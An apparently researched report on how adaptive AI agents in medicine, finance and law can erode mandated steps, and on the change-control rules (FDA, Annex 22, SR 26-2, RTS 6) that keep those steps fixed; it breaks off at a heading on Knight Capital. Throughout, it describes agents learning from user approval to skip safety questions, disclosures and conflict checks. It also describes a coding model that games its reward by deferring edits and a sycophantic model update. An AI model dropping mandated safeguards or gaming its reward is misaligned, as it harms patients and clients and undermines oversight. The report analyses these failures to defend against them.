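# Keeping mandated procedures fixed in AI agents that adapt to their users in medicine, finance and law

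## Adaptive agents, mandated procedures and change control

An AI agent is a program that combines a language model with tools, so that it can search records, fill in forms or place orders as well as write text. Many agents now also store information about their users. An agent is adaptive if its behaviour depends on what it has stored or learned from earlier use. This saves users from having to repeat their preferences, such as for short summaries.

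In medicine, finance and law, some steps are compulsory whatever the user prefers, because a law, a regulator, a professional duty or the firm's own compliance rules require them. An agent that adapts to its user may change those steps too. Such products already exist. DeepScribe's *AI that adapts to you. Not the other way around* advertises a scribe for clinical notes that improves with every edit the doctor makes. Harvey's *Memory is Here* (2026) announced a legal assistant that carries a lawyer's preferences into every later session, and Robinhood (2026) launched brokerage accounts in which a customer's own AI agent can trade.

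### How an agent learns from use

Learning from use means any lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by its interactions. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods by what they alter. Post-training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Memory and skills change only what surrounds the model. This division matters for compliance because people can read memory and skills stored as text files, but not parameters.

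The simplest form of adaptation is a set of notes, such as those that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes for itself as it works. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes plain text files on the user's own machine that hold working commands, debugging insights and preferences gathered from corrections. Every new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and the user can open, edit or delete any of the files. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's memory tool decide where the files are stored, so who can read them differs between products.

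An employer's instructions can enter the model's context alongside the notes. In Claude Code, the organisation's file loads first and users cannot exclude it. But Anthropic describes both notes and instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". The model is not guaranteed to follow them, and if two rules conflict it may pick one arbitrarily. A firm that needs certainty has to use a setting or script that takes effect regardless of what the model does.

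A user profile is a tidier store of facts and preferences about one person. Microsoft's Copilot assistant keeps one in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, containing things the user asks it to save and details inferred from past chats. According to Microsoft, as of May 2026 administrators could switch the feature off and could search and delete saved and inferred memories, but they could not restrict what kind of information was stored, and the audit log did not record memory actions. An August roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) lists keeping older versions as in development. Harvey makes its use of memory more visible by displaying each new memory on a confirmation card and citing in its answers the memories that shaped them. But the card goes to the lawyer, and Harvey promises that memories are "visible to no one else without your knowledge", which is good for privacy but less helpful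 to a risk department.

Engineers call an agent's saved instructions for a task a skill. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a skill suited to the task, carries it out and rewrites it in the light of feedback, while the model's parameters stay fixed. DeepScribe's customisations work similarly. The doctor edits a note, tells the software to learn, and then accepts the rules it proposes, which the doctor can reword in plain English. Anyone with access to a skill can read it, but reading it does not reveal where the agent will apply it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) raises this problem for programming agents, where a shared memory may carry a repair rule learned on one family of bugs into the prompts for quite different families. Skills need particular care here because a mandated procedure is also a written sequence of steps and may be stored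 in the same folder, where an agent with permission to rewrite skills could change it too.

Another method puts a small learned component around an unchanged model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, built one called FABLE. For each request it chooses how much of the conversation to use, whether to verify facts or ask for missing ones, and how to phrase the reply. In their customer-service test that made 18 possible combinations. The component then receives one score between −1 and 1 for the whole interaction, and its working assumption is

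expected score = b(c, a) + φ(c, a)·θ − λ·cost(c, a)

where c describes the request and a is the chosen combination. The default score b and the cost term are fixed in advance. The function φ turns request and choice into a list of features, and θ holds this user's weight for each feature. Only the estimate of θ, along with the interaction history, changes with use. It sits outside the model, one per user, and an engineer can look up which choices it favours, although a compliance officer would probably need help. Adapters such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) are a relative of this method. Jiang and colleagues report that LoRA training touches less than 1% of a model's parameters, but those are no more legible than the rest.

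Retraining changes the model itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains Composer, a programming model, in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its evaluations and deploys the result. Retraining produces no readable note of what changed, so the developer can inspect the change only by testing the model's behaviour. The new version also goes to people who had no part in the feedback.

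### Preferences, authorised settings and mandated procedures

A user preference is a way of working that the user may choose freely, such as length, format or order of presentation. A mandated procedure is a step, limit, check or disclosure that law, a regulator, a professional duty or a firm's compliance rules require whatever the user prefers. Jin and colleagues make the same distinction in their software, where permissions and mandatory confirmations "are not preferences at all" and restrict the available actions before any learning begins.

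A third class is needed for authorised settings, which can be changed, but only by a particular person with the authority to do so. A doctor's dosing plan, unlike a fixed rule, differs from patient to patient and may change every month, but neither the patient nor the agent should change it. Other examples are a trading limit that a brokerage supervisor approves and a law firm's list of who may open a new matter. The classes are based on who may make a change, not on importance, and a wrong dosing plan can do more harm than a missing disclosure.

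The class also depends on the situation. An agent's confirmation before deleting a file is a matter of taste if the file is an old to-do list, but may be a legal matter if it is a medical record. A preference can also interfere with a required step even when its wording doesn't refer to that step. One of Harvey's sample memories limits emails to a certain client to 150 words, which becomes a problem when an email must include a long mandatory warning.

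Section 29(a) of the U.S. Securities Exchange Act voids any provision that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act, with rules under it, or with the rules of a self-regulatory organisation. If a signed waiver has no force, a user's habit of closing a disclosure window can hardly have any. The section does not cover disclosures required only by a firm's own rules, so whoever configures the agent needs to know where each requirement comes from.

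Three hypothetical cases will show the problem in each field.

A patient with diabetes uses an agent to work out each insulin dose, much as patients do with the product UpDoc. The doctor has set the starting dose, the size of each increase and the maximum dose. Before every dose, the agent must ask about missed meals, illness and symptoms of low blood sugar. The patient always answers that everything is fine, and wants fewer questions.

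A brokerage customer trades through an agent that must show a risk disclosure before certain orders. The customer always dismisses the disclosure within a second and has never commented on it.

A law partner uses an agent to open new matters. The firm requires a conflict check first, which is a search for existing or former clients whose interests clash with the new client's. The partner feels sure of knowing the clients, so always skips the check.

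### How the step disappears

None of these users has told the agent to break a rule, and only the patient has asked for anything. Suppose the agent learns from approval, meaning any sign that the user liked or disliked what it did.

In the patient's case, if the designers of an agent with a component like FABLE let it vary the safety questions, each round of questions gets a poor score and the weight on asking falls. Because feedback is scarce, Jin and colleagues want evidence that a user dislikes unnecessary clarification to carry over to every combination that includes clarification. Irritation at being asked which pharmacy to use could therefore lower the odds of a question about fainting. Their remedy is to have the surrounding system remove forbidden choices first, so that the algorithm chooses only from a permitted action set. A heavy penalty would not guarantee this, because the algorithm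 explores by drawing θ at random from its current estimate, and an optimistic draw can outweigh the penalty. The remedy works only if someone has recognised the safety questions as mandatory and labelled them.

An agent's notes about its user can apply too broadly. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) show in *The Memory Trap* how "go ahead, no need to check with me", said during a routine clean-up, turns into the note "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". They write a memory as a pair, the action and the context in which it was right. The full note is (act, c₀), and the careless one is (act, ·), with the context left blank. If acting at once is right in c₀ and harmful everywhere else, an agent that follows the full note exactly never does harm, while one that follows the careless note does harm in a share P(x ≠ c₀) of situations. Here the overgeneralisation happens when the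 note is written. It can also happen when the note is read, if the agent infers a wider rule even though the note keeps its context. In their experiments, raw transcripts were enough to cause this.

The brokerage customer fits this pattern closely. An agent that sees the customer dismiss the disclosure during small purchases of an index fund might write "user skips warnings, go straight to the order", and act on that note months later when placing a far riskier trade. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns pre-trade warnings, and another that places the order. Unless the broker's system requires the simulation before it accepts an order, the agent can learn to call only the second tool.

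The law partner might save a standing instruction to skip the check, like those Harvey saves and applies in every agent the lawyer uses. A confirmation card would be accurate but of little use, because the partner approving it is the one who wants to skip the check. The instruction might not even come from the partner. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant made a suggestion, the user ignored it and asked when their passport expired, and the memory system LangMem stored the suggestion as the user's own preference. If an agent once offered to skip the check for existing clients, that offer could likewise be stored as the partner's preference and later treated as permission.

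Retraining does the same thing on a larger scale and with less warning. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and Jackson and colleagues found that it had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. That flaw led Composer to ask too many questions, whereas a reward based on patients' satisfaction would presumably lead an agent to ask too few.

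Indirect signals are also hard to interpret. In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise written rules about what each user wanted it to remember. When users corrected its answers without stating the preference behind the correction, 46.1% of the substantive revisions moved away from what the user wanted and 37.1% moved towards it. Better inference would help with that, but it would not keep the agent from dropping the safety questions, because the patient really does dislike them. The questions are useful on the rare occasion when the answer is yes, and until then all the feedback the agent receives suggests that they waste time. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerages, warns that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". The three cases are harder to deal with because the agent does roughly what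 each user wants.

### The life of one change

Change control is the practice of assessing, testing, approving and recording every change to a system before it takes effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case from outside the regulated professions that helps illustrate these steps. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days.

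The process starts from a baseline, the exact version in service, which here was the previous GPT-4o. In regulated work, the baseline also has documented evidence that it does what it is required to do, and engineers call this a validated state. The next step is the request, which here bundled several improvements, including better use of memory and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the impact assessment, someone works out what else the change could disturb. Each improvement had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI later came to believe that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

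OpenAI tested the model with standard evaluation sets, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert staff and a trial on a small number of users. Much of this kind of testing consists of regression tests, fixed sets of cases that engineers rerun after a change to check that required behaviour has not altered. These tests catch only the problems somebody thought to include, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The model scored well and the trial users liked it, but some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh this evidence when deciding whether to approve the model. It chose to launch, and has since called that decision wrong.

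The company released the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday night staff were changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a full rollback to the baseline, which took about 24 hours. Documentation was the weakest part of the process, because the company had not announced the update and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed.

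A learned preference usually goes through far less change control. When a doctor accepts a customisation, it applies to the next encounter, and DeepScribe advertises as a benefit that no support request is needed. That is a benefit for house style, but if a required part of the note could be changed the same way, one person would request, test and approve the change with a single click. If the preference store also keeps no log or old versions, as was the case with Copilot's in May, there is no record of the change and no easy way to reverse it.

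There are four main ways to handle this mismatch. The first is to forbid learning in use. The agent runs on a locked model, whose parameters change only with a new release, and stores no lessons from its users elsewhere. The second is to approve changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it authorises a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The third is to keep the procedure outside the part that learns. Separate software, called a runtime check, tests each proposed action against the rulebook (the written set of mandated procedures) before the agent carries it out. The fourth is to let the agent keep learning under supervision and rely on people and monitoring to detect and reverse bad changes.

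## The case for clinical software that does not learn in use

The argument for locking clinical software is that trust in it rests on testing. A maker tests one version with one set of settings, and the results apply to the next version only if someone can show that the changes did not affect the tested behaviour. An agent that adapts to a patient at home drifts from the tested version without anyone showing this, so after a few months the maker's evidence is about a version the patient no longer uses.

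The diabetes patient who wanted fewer questions would call the adapted agent better, and might be right, but nobody is in a position to know. Locking the software also lets evidence accumulate. If ten thousand patients use the same version, a fault that appears in one home is present in all of them, and the maker can remove it with one correction. The maker can infer much less about the other agents from a single incident when each has learned something different.

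Some evidence about a system still applies after the system changes. If only the colour of a button changes, almost all of it does, so the claim that a changed system has no evidence is too strong if taken literally. Somebody has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies, and makers of medical devices already have a procedure for that.

### Change control for medical devices

US device makers work under the FDA's quality rules, known as Part 820. In February 2026, the FDA replaced most of the requirements in these rules with ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, according to a note in its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). The FDA considers the old requirements and ISO 13485 substantially similar when taken as a whole. A separate standard, IEC 62304, covers the life cycle of medical device software.

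The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out how a device maker handles a proposed software change. Patches, bug fixes and tweaks all count as design changes. The maker first assesses how the change could affect safety or effectiveness, including unintended effects, such as an operating-system upgrade disrupting the device's drivers. Engineers then run their usual tests and return to the assessment if a result is unexpected. Someone reviews and approves the change, and the maker keeps a record that an FDA investigator can ask to see. For many changes, the maker does not need to submit a new 510(k).

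This guidance predates the new Part 820 and refers to sections of the old one. In a note at the start of a companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the FDA encourages manufacturers to check the current rules.

### When a change needs a new clearance

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notice in which the maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A changed device needs a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse, or alters its intended use in a major way. The maker may not sell the changed version until the FDA has cleared it. For software, the FDA recommends working through five questions:

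1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control?
4. Does it create or alter a safeguard against such harm?
5. Could it significantly affect how the device performs its clinical function?

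If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the maker can usually just document the change, but a yes to any of the last three usually means a new 510(k). If the assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker must submit even when every test passes.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the problem with the insulin agent. A surgical robot stops moving when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The maker widens the limit to reduce false alarms, and its own analysis finds the wider limit still safe. The change still needs a new 510(k), because the limit was a safeguard against serious harm and the new value no longer meets the cleared specification. If the insulin agent had also been cleared through a 510(k), its questions about illness and low blood sugar would be safeguards too. The patient wants fewer questions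 because they never turn up a problem, much as the robot's maker wanted fewer false alarms.

Makers can still respond to what users do. In another FDA example, a company removes a measurement from a brain-activity monitor after a survey suggests that customers do not use it in clinical decisions. The FDA finds no new or altered risk at the third question and moves on to the fourth. The maker still has to work through the questions before making the change, whereas an agent that learns from users' habits would stop showing the measurement without doing so.

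The FDA's guidance also counts against learning in use because of how it treats small changes. It has makers compare every new version with the device as last cleared, and make a new submission once the changes together cross the threshold. An agent that dropped one safety question a month would look almost the same from one month to the next, but the dropped questions would add up.

The second argument concerns rare harms. Software failures are systematic, so makers cannot estimate their probability with the usual statistics. If makers cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA tells them to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. An agent that learns from approval does nearly the opposite, because almost all the answers it learns from are harmless.

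### Testing and records

The FDA first issued its guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025 and replaced it with the current text on 3 February 2026. The guidance applies to software that companies use to manufacture medical devices and run their quality systems, not to software in the devices themselves, but it usefully explains what keeping a validated state involves.

The amount of testing depends on what could go wrong. Under the FDA's scheme, a feature carries a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety. An event such as a power cut can be foreseeable without being likely. Software that orders materials for a production line carries a moderate risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but a high risk if the software also does the checking. The maker may then need detailed scripted tests, when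 letting a tester explore the software freely would otherwise have been enough.

The guidance includes a sample record for "Spreadsheet X, Version 1.2", a low-risk spreadsheet that graphs data on defective products. A tester typed text into a field meant for numbers and got an error. The company added a rule that allows only numbers in that field. Even after this small change, it tested the spreadsheet again and recorded who did the work and when. An agent that keeps learning has no stable version number to enter in such a record.

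This guidance only partly supports locking, however. It covers AI tools and does not exclude those that learn, and it lets companies count continuous monitoring and repeated testing as part of their evidence. It requires the software to remain in a state of control throughout its life. Locking is the simplest way to achieve that, but may not be the only way.

Part 11 of the same title of federal regulations (eCFR) covers electronic records. It limits access to authorised people and requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes must not hide earlier information. A memory store like Copilot's in May, where the audit log left out memory actions, would not meet the audit-trail requirement.

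However, Part 11 applies only to records that other FDA rules require. The FDA gives the example of routine activity logs, which Part 11 does not cover if the company does not need them as evidence of a validated state. Part 11 probably does not cover most learned preferences either. Excluding a preference becomes harder to defend once it can alter a validated step, because the company would then need a record of it to show what the software was doing on a given day.

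### Europe's draft rule for drug manufacturing

European regulators have proposed a much blunter rule in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines. PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission. The draft allows only static, deterministic models in critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Static models do not adapt their performance during use by incorporating new data, and deterministic models always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning, models with probabilistic output and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Language models may help with less critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

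The draft annex supplements Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general. IFPMA (2026), the international federation of drug companies, traces the draft's basis to the GMP chapter on documentation, and most of the draft concerns evidence. Before testing, an expert in the manufacturing process describes the inputs the model will meet, including rare ones, and sets acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The test data must not be used in training, and anyone who has had access to it should train the same model only alongside a colleague who has not.

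Before the model goes into service, the company puts it under change control, along with the computer system around it and the whole process it assists. If any of these changes, someone has to document the change, decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to. These rules extend the argument about versions to everything the model depends on.

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In February, the European Medicines Agency had about 1,300 public comments to work through and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). By June, the expected date had slipped to early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes*, 2026).

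The draft annex's exclusion of learning systems is under review and may be dropped, so the draft does not show that European regulators have settled on locking. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July to hear from experts. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and how companies should validate them. The agency also asks whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

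Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that lifting the ban would not matter much, because language models fit the rest of the draft so badly that they could remain excluded in practice. A drug company that does not know what text a model learned from cannot prove that the text did not include its test cases. The model's explanations come after the fact, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

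### Rules that stop without anyone noticing

Hospitals have long experience of safety rules that fail without an obvious sign. Their record systems contain decision support, such as warnings about risky prescriptions and prompts for overdue tests. Wright and colleagues reported in 2016 that an alert about thyroid tests had stopped firing after a drug's code changed. Such failures are hard to spot because a screen with a missing alert looks the same as the screen of a patient who doesn't need one.

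*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an alert that was supposed to warn doctors who prescribed two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, to the same patient. It failed because an organisation had switched off duplicate warnings for drugs given by different routes, so a patient already taking an anticoagulant by mouth could receive another by injection without any alert. The exception makes sense for many drugs. For example, a patient can safely use an antifungal shampoo while taking the same antifungal as a tablet. But the organisation applied the exception across the whole record system instead of setting it drug by drug. An agent makes the same mistake when it saves "do not ask for confirmation" without the context in which the user said it.

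Neither case involved software that learned, so both support change control more directly than they support locking. The thyroid rule was, in effect, locked. It failed because the drug codes it relied on changed, and freezing the rule alone would not have prevented that. The draft Annex 22 addresses this problem by putting the surrounding system and process under change control as well as the model.

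The cases still support locking in one respect. If a hospital can lose an alert through one deliberate change to a drug code, it will struggle to keep track of thousands of small changes that nobody requested. Those changes would also be harder to trace, because a drug code has an owner who knows when it changed.

### What locking costs

A locked model stays the same while its surroundings change. PIC/S would have companies monitor both the model's performance and its inputs, and gives a change in lighting as an example of what can disrupt a system. Monitoring detects a decline, but repairing it takes a new release, with new tests and sometimes a new clearance. Until then, people keep using a model they know is getting worse. A system that learned from its recent errors might recover sooner.

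Locked models can also work poorly in settings their makers did not anticipate. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company's tool for rating deviations, which are departures from the required manufacturing process. It rated every deviation at one site as medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool gave lower scores when it did not find familiar words such as "sterile".

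Learning from the quality team's approvals at the new site would have reinforced the tool's mistake. The team had approved the ratings, each of which looked reasonable alone, and the pattern appeared only when reviewers compared several months of results. The company tightened change control, so using the tool at a site it has not been trained on now requires a formal change and an assessment first.

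Defenders of locked software have a harder time answering the objection that patients can work around it. A patient who is tired of the same three questions can tap "fine" without reading them, or calculate a dose with an ordinary chatbot that doesn't enforce a maximum. The maker would then have excellent evidence about a version the patient no longer really uses, which is the same complaint that supporters of locking make about agents that learn. A safety case that covers only the software, and not how patients use it, will miss this problem.

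The defenders' best reply is that a locked product can still improve. The maker can gather complaints from all its users, change the product, test it and release it to everyone. Under the FDA's test, changes to a device's appearance that do not affect clinical use are unlikely to need a new 510(k). When a maker has several changes ready and only one needs clearance, it can release the others immediately if they work without that one. The insulin agent could keep every question but put them all on one screen with large buttons, which would take the patient less effort. If the main problem is waiting for clearance, a predetermined change control plan may shorten the wait.

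New releases deal fairly well with decay and local fit, provided the maker has the staff and money to keep issuing them. They do little for individual taste. No company will test and publish a new version because one doctor likes short paragraphs, but an agent with memory can store that preference and follow it.

### Whether a locked model with a growing memory is still locked

If an agent learns only through notes, its model's parameters never change in use. The draft Annex 22 is inconsistent about whether such an agent counts as static. Its glossary defines a static model as one "where all parameters have been finally set", which includes the agent. Its opening section describes static models as those that do not adapt their performance during use by incorporating new data, which excludes the agent, because the purpose of its memory is to adapt its performance. This conflict has little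 effect on language models under the present draft, which excludes them from critical uses anyway, but it will matter a good deal if the final version allows them in those uses.

If an agent keeps notes on a patient, the patient could enter the same blood-sugar reading on two mornings and get the safety questions on only one of them. A maker might argue that the notes are only another input, so the model counts as deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same request and the same notes. Under that definition, the process expert must describe the whole range of possible notes in advance, and the test data must represent it. But the agent writes the notes itself, and nobody can list beforehand what it will write.

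If the memory is part of the system instead, PIC/S's change-control clause applies to it, and someone has to document each new note as a change and assess whether it requires retesting. A company could do that for a few notes a month, but hardly for an assistant that saves several a day for every user.

The FDA's 2017 guidance supports the same conclusion. It defines software as the electronic instructions that control the actions or output of a medical device. The agency presumably had program code in mind, but a saved note that tells an agent to skip the safety questions also fits the definition fairly well. A stored blood-sugar reading does not, because it is information the agent uses, not an instruction.

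Ordinary devices also store settings, and a monitor is not considered a new version when a nurse turns down its volume. The maker knew the range of the volume control and could test it. Some kinds of learning can be tested in the same way. For example, an engineer could try all 18 combinations open to Jin and colleagues' component. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten independent yes-or-no preferences to more than a million for twenty. A maker could still cover many of those by sampling if the preferences do not interact. Free-text notes have no fixed list of combinations to sample from.

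A product with a memory is still locked, meaning that the evidence for it still applies, only if the maker has tested the range of things the memory can hold or has shown that none of them can affect a mandated step. A stored preference for large print easily meets this condition, but a note that a patient is always fine does not, even though the model's parameters have not changed since testing.

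## How financial firms control changes to models and trading software

A bank could not rely on locked models for long. Suppose it uses borrowers' income, debts and payment history to predict whether they will default, and weights each factor based on past loans. When unemployment rises, borrowers with the same records default more often, so the bank refits the weights to newer loans. Bankers do this routinely and call it re-estimation or recalibration.

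Financial regulators have focused less on preventing changes to models and software than on dividing the power to make them. A bank's modellers may revise a model, but someone with no stake in the result has to check important revisions. Trading software can lose money faster than anyone can check it, so regulators also require hard limits on orders and put those limits outside the control of the people they restrict. An adaptive agent could keep learning under the same arrangement, provided that neither the agent nor its user could approve an important change or move a limit.

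### The American guidance and its replacement

*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main American text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The word is broader in AI, where a language model may produce only text.

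The guidance centered on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Validators were generally supposed to be staff who had not built or used the model and would not benefit if it passed. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent party then reviewed it critically. The Federal Reserve expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

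On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued at the same time. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge but drops the annual review. Each bank now sets how often it validates a model according to the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. The agencies state that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

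A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their general risk-management practices to choose controls for these systems. The OCC said in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon ask the industry for information about its use of AI, including agents. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

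The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to work out the problems of agentic AI themselves. They do, but the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, would not have helped them much either. Its definition of a model included methods based on expert judgement only if the output was a number, so an assistant that drafts emails or fills in order forms was never clearly a model. For approaches outside the definition, regulators asked only for "a rigorous control process", in a footnote.

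### What a validator checks

The bank first needs a list of its models. Under SR 11-7 this inventory covered models in use, in development and recently retired. SR 26-2 describes keeping an inventory as common industry practice, and calls for it to include enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together.

Next the bank ranks its models, a step bankers call tiering, so that it can most closely examine those whose errors would matter most. SR 26-2 bases materiality on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, for example the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps it meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks ranks above one that does neither. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than identify it and watch for signs that it is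 becoming material.

This ranking fits mandated procedures imperfectly, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If the brokerage customer's agent stops showing a risk disclosure, the firm loses nothing until somebody complains or an examiner notices. The agent would therefore rank near the bottom by exposure. It might rank higher by purpose, but only if whoever fills in the inventory recognises that showing the disclosure is part of the agent's purpose.

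Validation has three parts. First, the validator examines the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the credit model gives 1,000 borrowers each a 3% chance of default, about 30 should default, and if 60 do, the bank has to consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The third is ongoing monitoring to check whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model less reliable.

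Banks have more freedom to use a changed model before it is approved than makers of medical devices, who must sometimes wait for clearance. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but the agencies accept that a bank may have to use one sooner to meet an urgent business need. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated.

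Outcomes analysis is the hardest part of model validation to apply to an agent that adapts to each customer. It needs many comparable cases and a result to compare them with. If a customer trades twice a month, a validator has only about two dozen cases a year. The results also won't reveal a missing disclosure, since most trades without one turn out fine.

### When a change is material

The longer text attached to SR 11-7 asked for strict change control over the program code of banks' models, so that only approved people could change it and the bank could audit every change. It also told banks to validate material changes to their models, but did not define "material". SR 26-2 gives no threshold either, though it lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect when a bank validates, and recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose.

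Each bank therefore decides for itself which changes are material. It might treat refitting the same weights to another year of loans as routine, and adding a new factor or lending to a new kind of borrower as material. This works well when changes are few and a person makes each one, but badly for a model that constantly adjusts itself, because each adjustment may count as routine however much the model changes overall.

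British regulators have dealt with this more directly. The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out what its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), expects of banks, building societies and large investment firms permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It took effect in May 2024. Its five principles would mostly be familiar to an American banker: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model is wrong.

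According to the Bank of England's *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's final text merged its expectation for models that recalibrate dynamically with its clause on model changes. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) adds that the PRA had clarified what it expects firms to do about the cumulative changes from recalibration. So a British bank cannot treat a self-adjusting model as unchanged just because nobody decided to change it.

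The sum matters because small changes compound. Suppose a bank reviews any weight that moves by more than 5% in a month. A weight that grows by 1% a month never triggers a review, but after a year it has grown by nearly 13% (1.01¹² ≈ 1.127). The FDA's comparison with the last cleared version guards against the same gradual drift in medical devices.

An engineer could store the user weights from the last validation of Jin and colleagues' component, measure how far the current weights have moved from them, and send the component for review if the distance exceeds a set limit. Changes in written notes are harder to measure because the notes are not numbers. An agent with the notes "prefers short answers" and "knows index funds well" might leave out a warning that it would have shown with only one of those notes.

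### Limits that the trader cannot move

Validation takes days or weeks, but a trading program can send thousands of orders in a second. Regulators therefore add trading controls that do not depend on anyone understanding the program.

In the United States, the main provision is rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when they let customers trade through that access. The broker must have controls that block orders if they exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, appear to be duplicates, or have a price or size that looks mistaken. It must also have controls designed to ensure compliance with regulatory requirements. Each year the broker must review whether these controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

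Paragraph (d) of the rule puts these controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control. A narrow exception lets a broker allocate certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. Otherwise, a hedge fund may write any trading program it likes, but it cannot raise the limit on the program's orders. A retail customer's AI agent cannot raise the limit either, however much it learns about the customer's appetite for risk. The broker whose access carries the order to the exchange controls the limit, and that broker may not be the firm where the customer opened an account.

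The European Union's counterpart is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. It covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and regulates both changes to the program and limits on its orders.

A firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working under stressed conditions. A person designated by senior management authorises the deployment, and the firm releases the algorithm cautiously, with preset limits on factors such as the number of instruments it trades and the size of its positions. A designated person also reviews any later material change to the live environment and examines larger changes in more depth. The firm must record when each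 material change to the software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

Most adaptive agents would have trouble meeting that last requirement. When a user dismisses warnings for a year and the agent concludes that the user dislikes them, the date of the change is easy to record. But it is unclear whether the agent or the user made the change, and in the usual design nobody approved it.

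RTS 6 also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends, as well as a way to cancel all the firm's outstanding orders at once. If a firm gives clients direct electronic access to a market, it must apply its own controls to their orders, separate from the clients' own, and only the firm may set or change the limits. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can temporarily override its controls for a specific trade they have blocked, after the risk function has verified the order and a designated individual has authorised it. An agent that learns from approval, however, would tend to keep making an exception after it had been authorised once.

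### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

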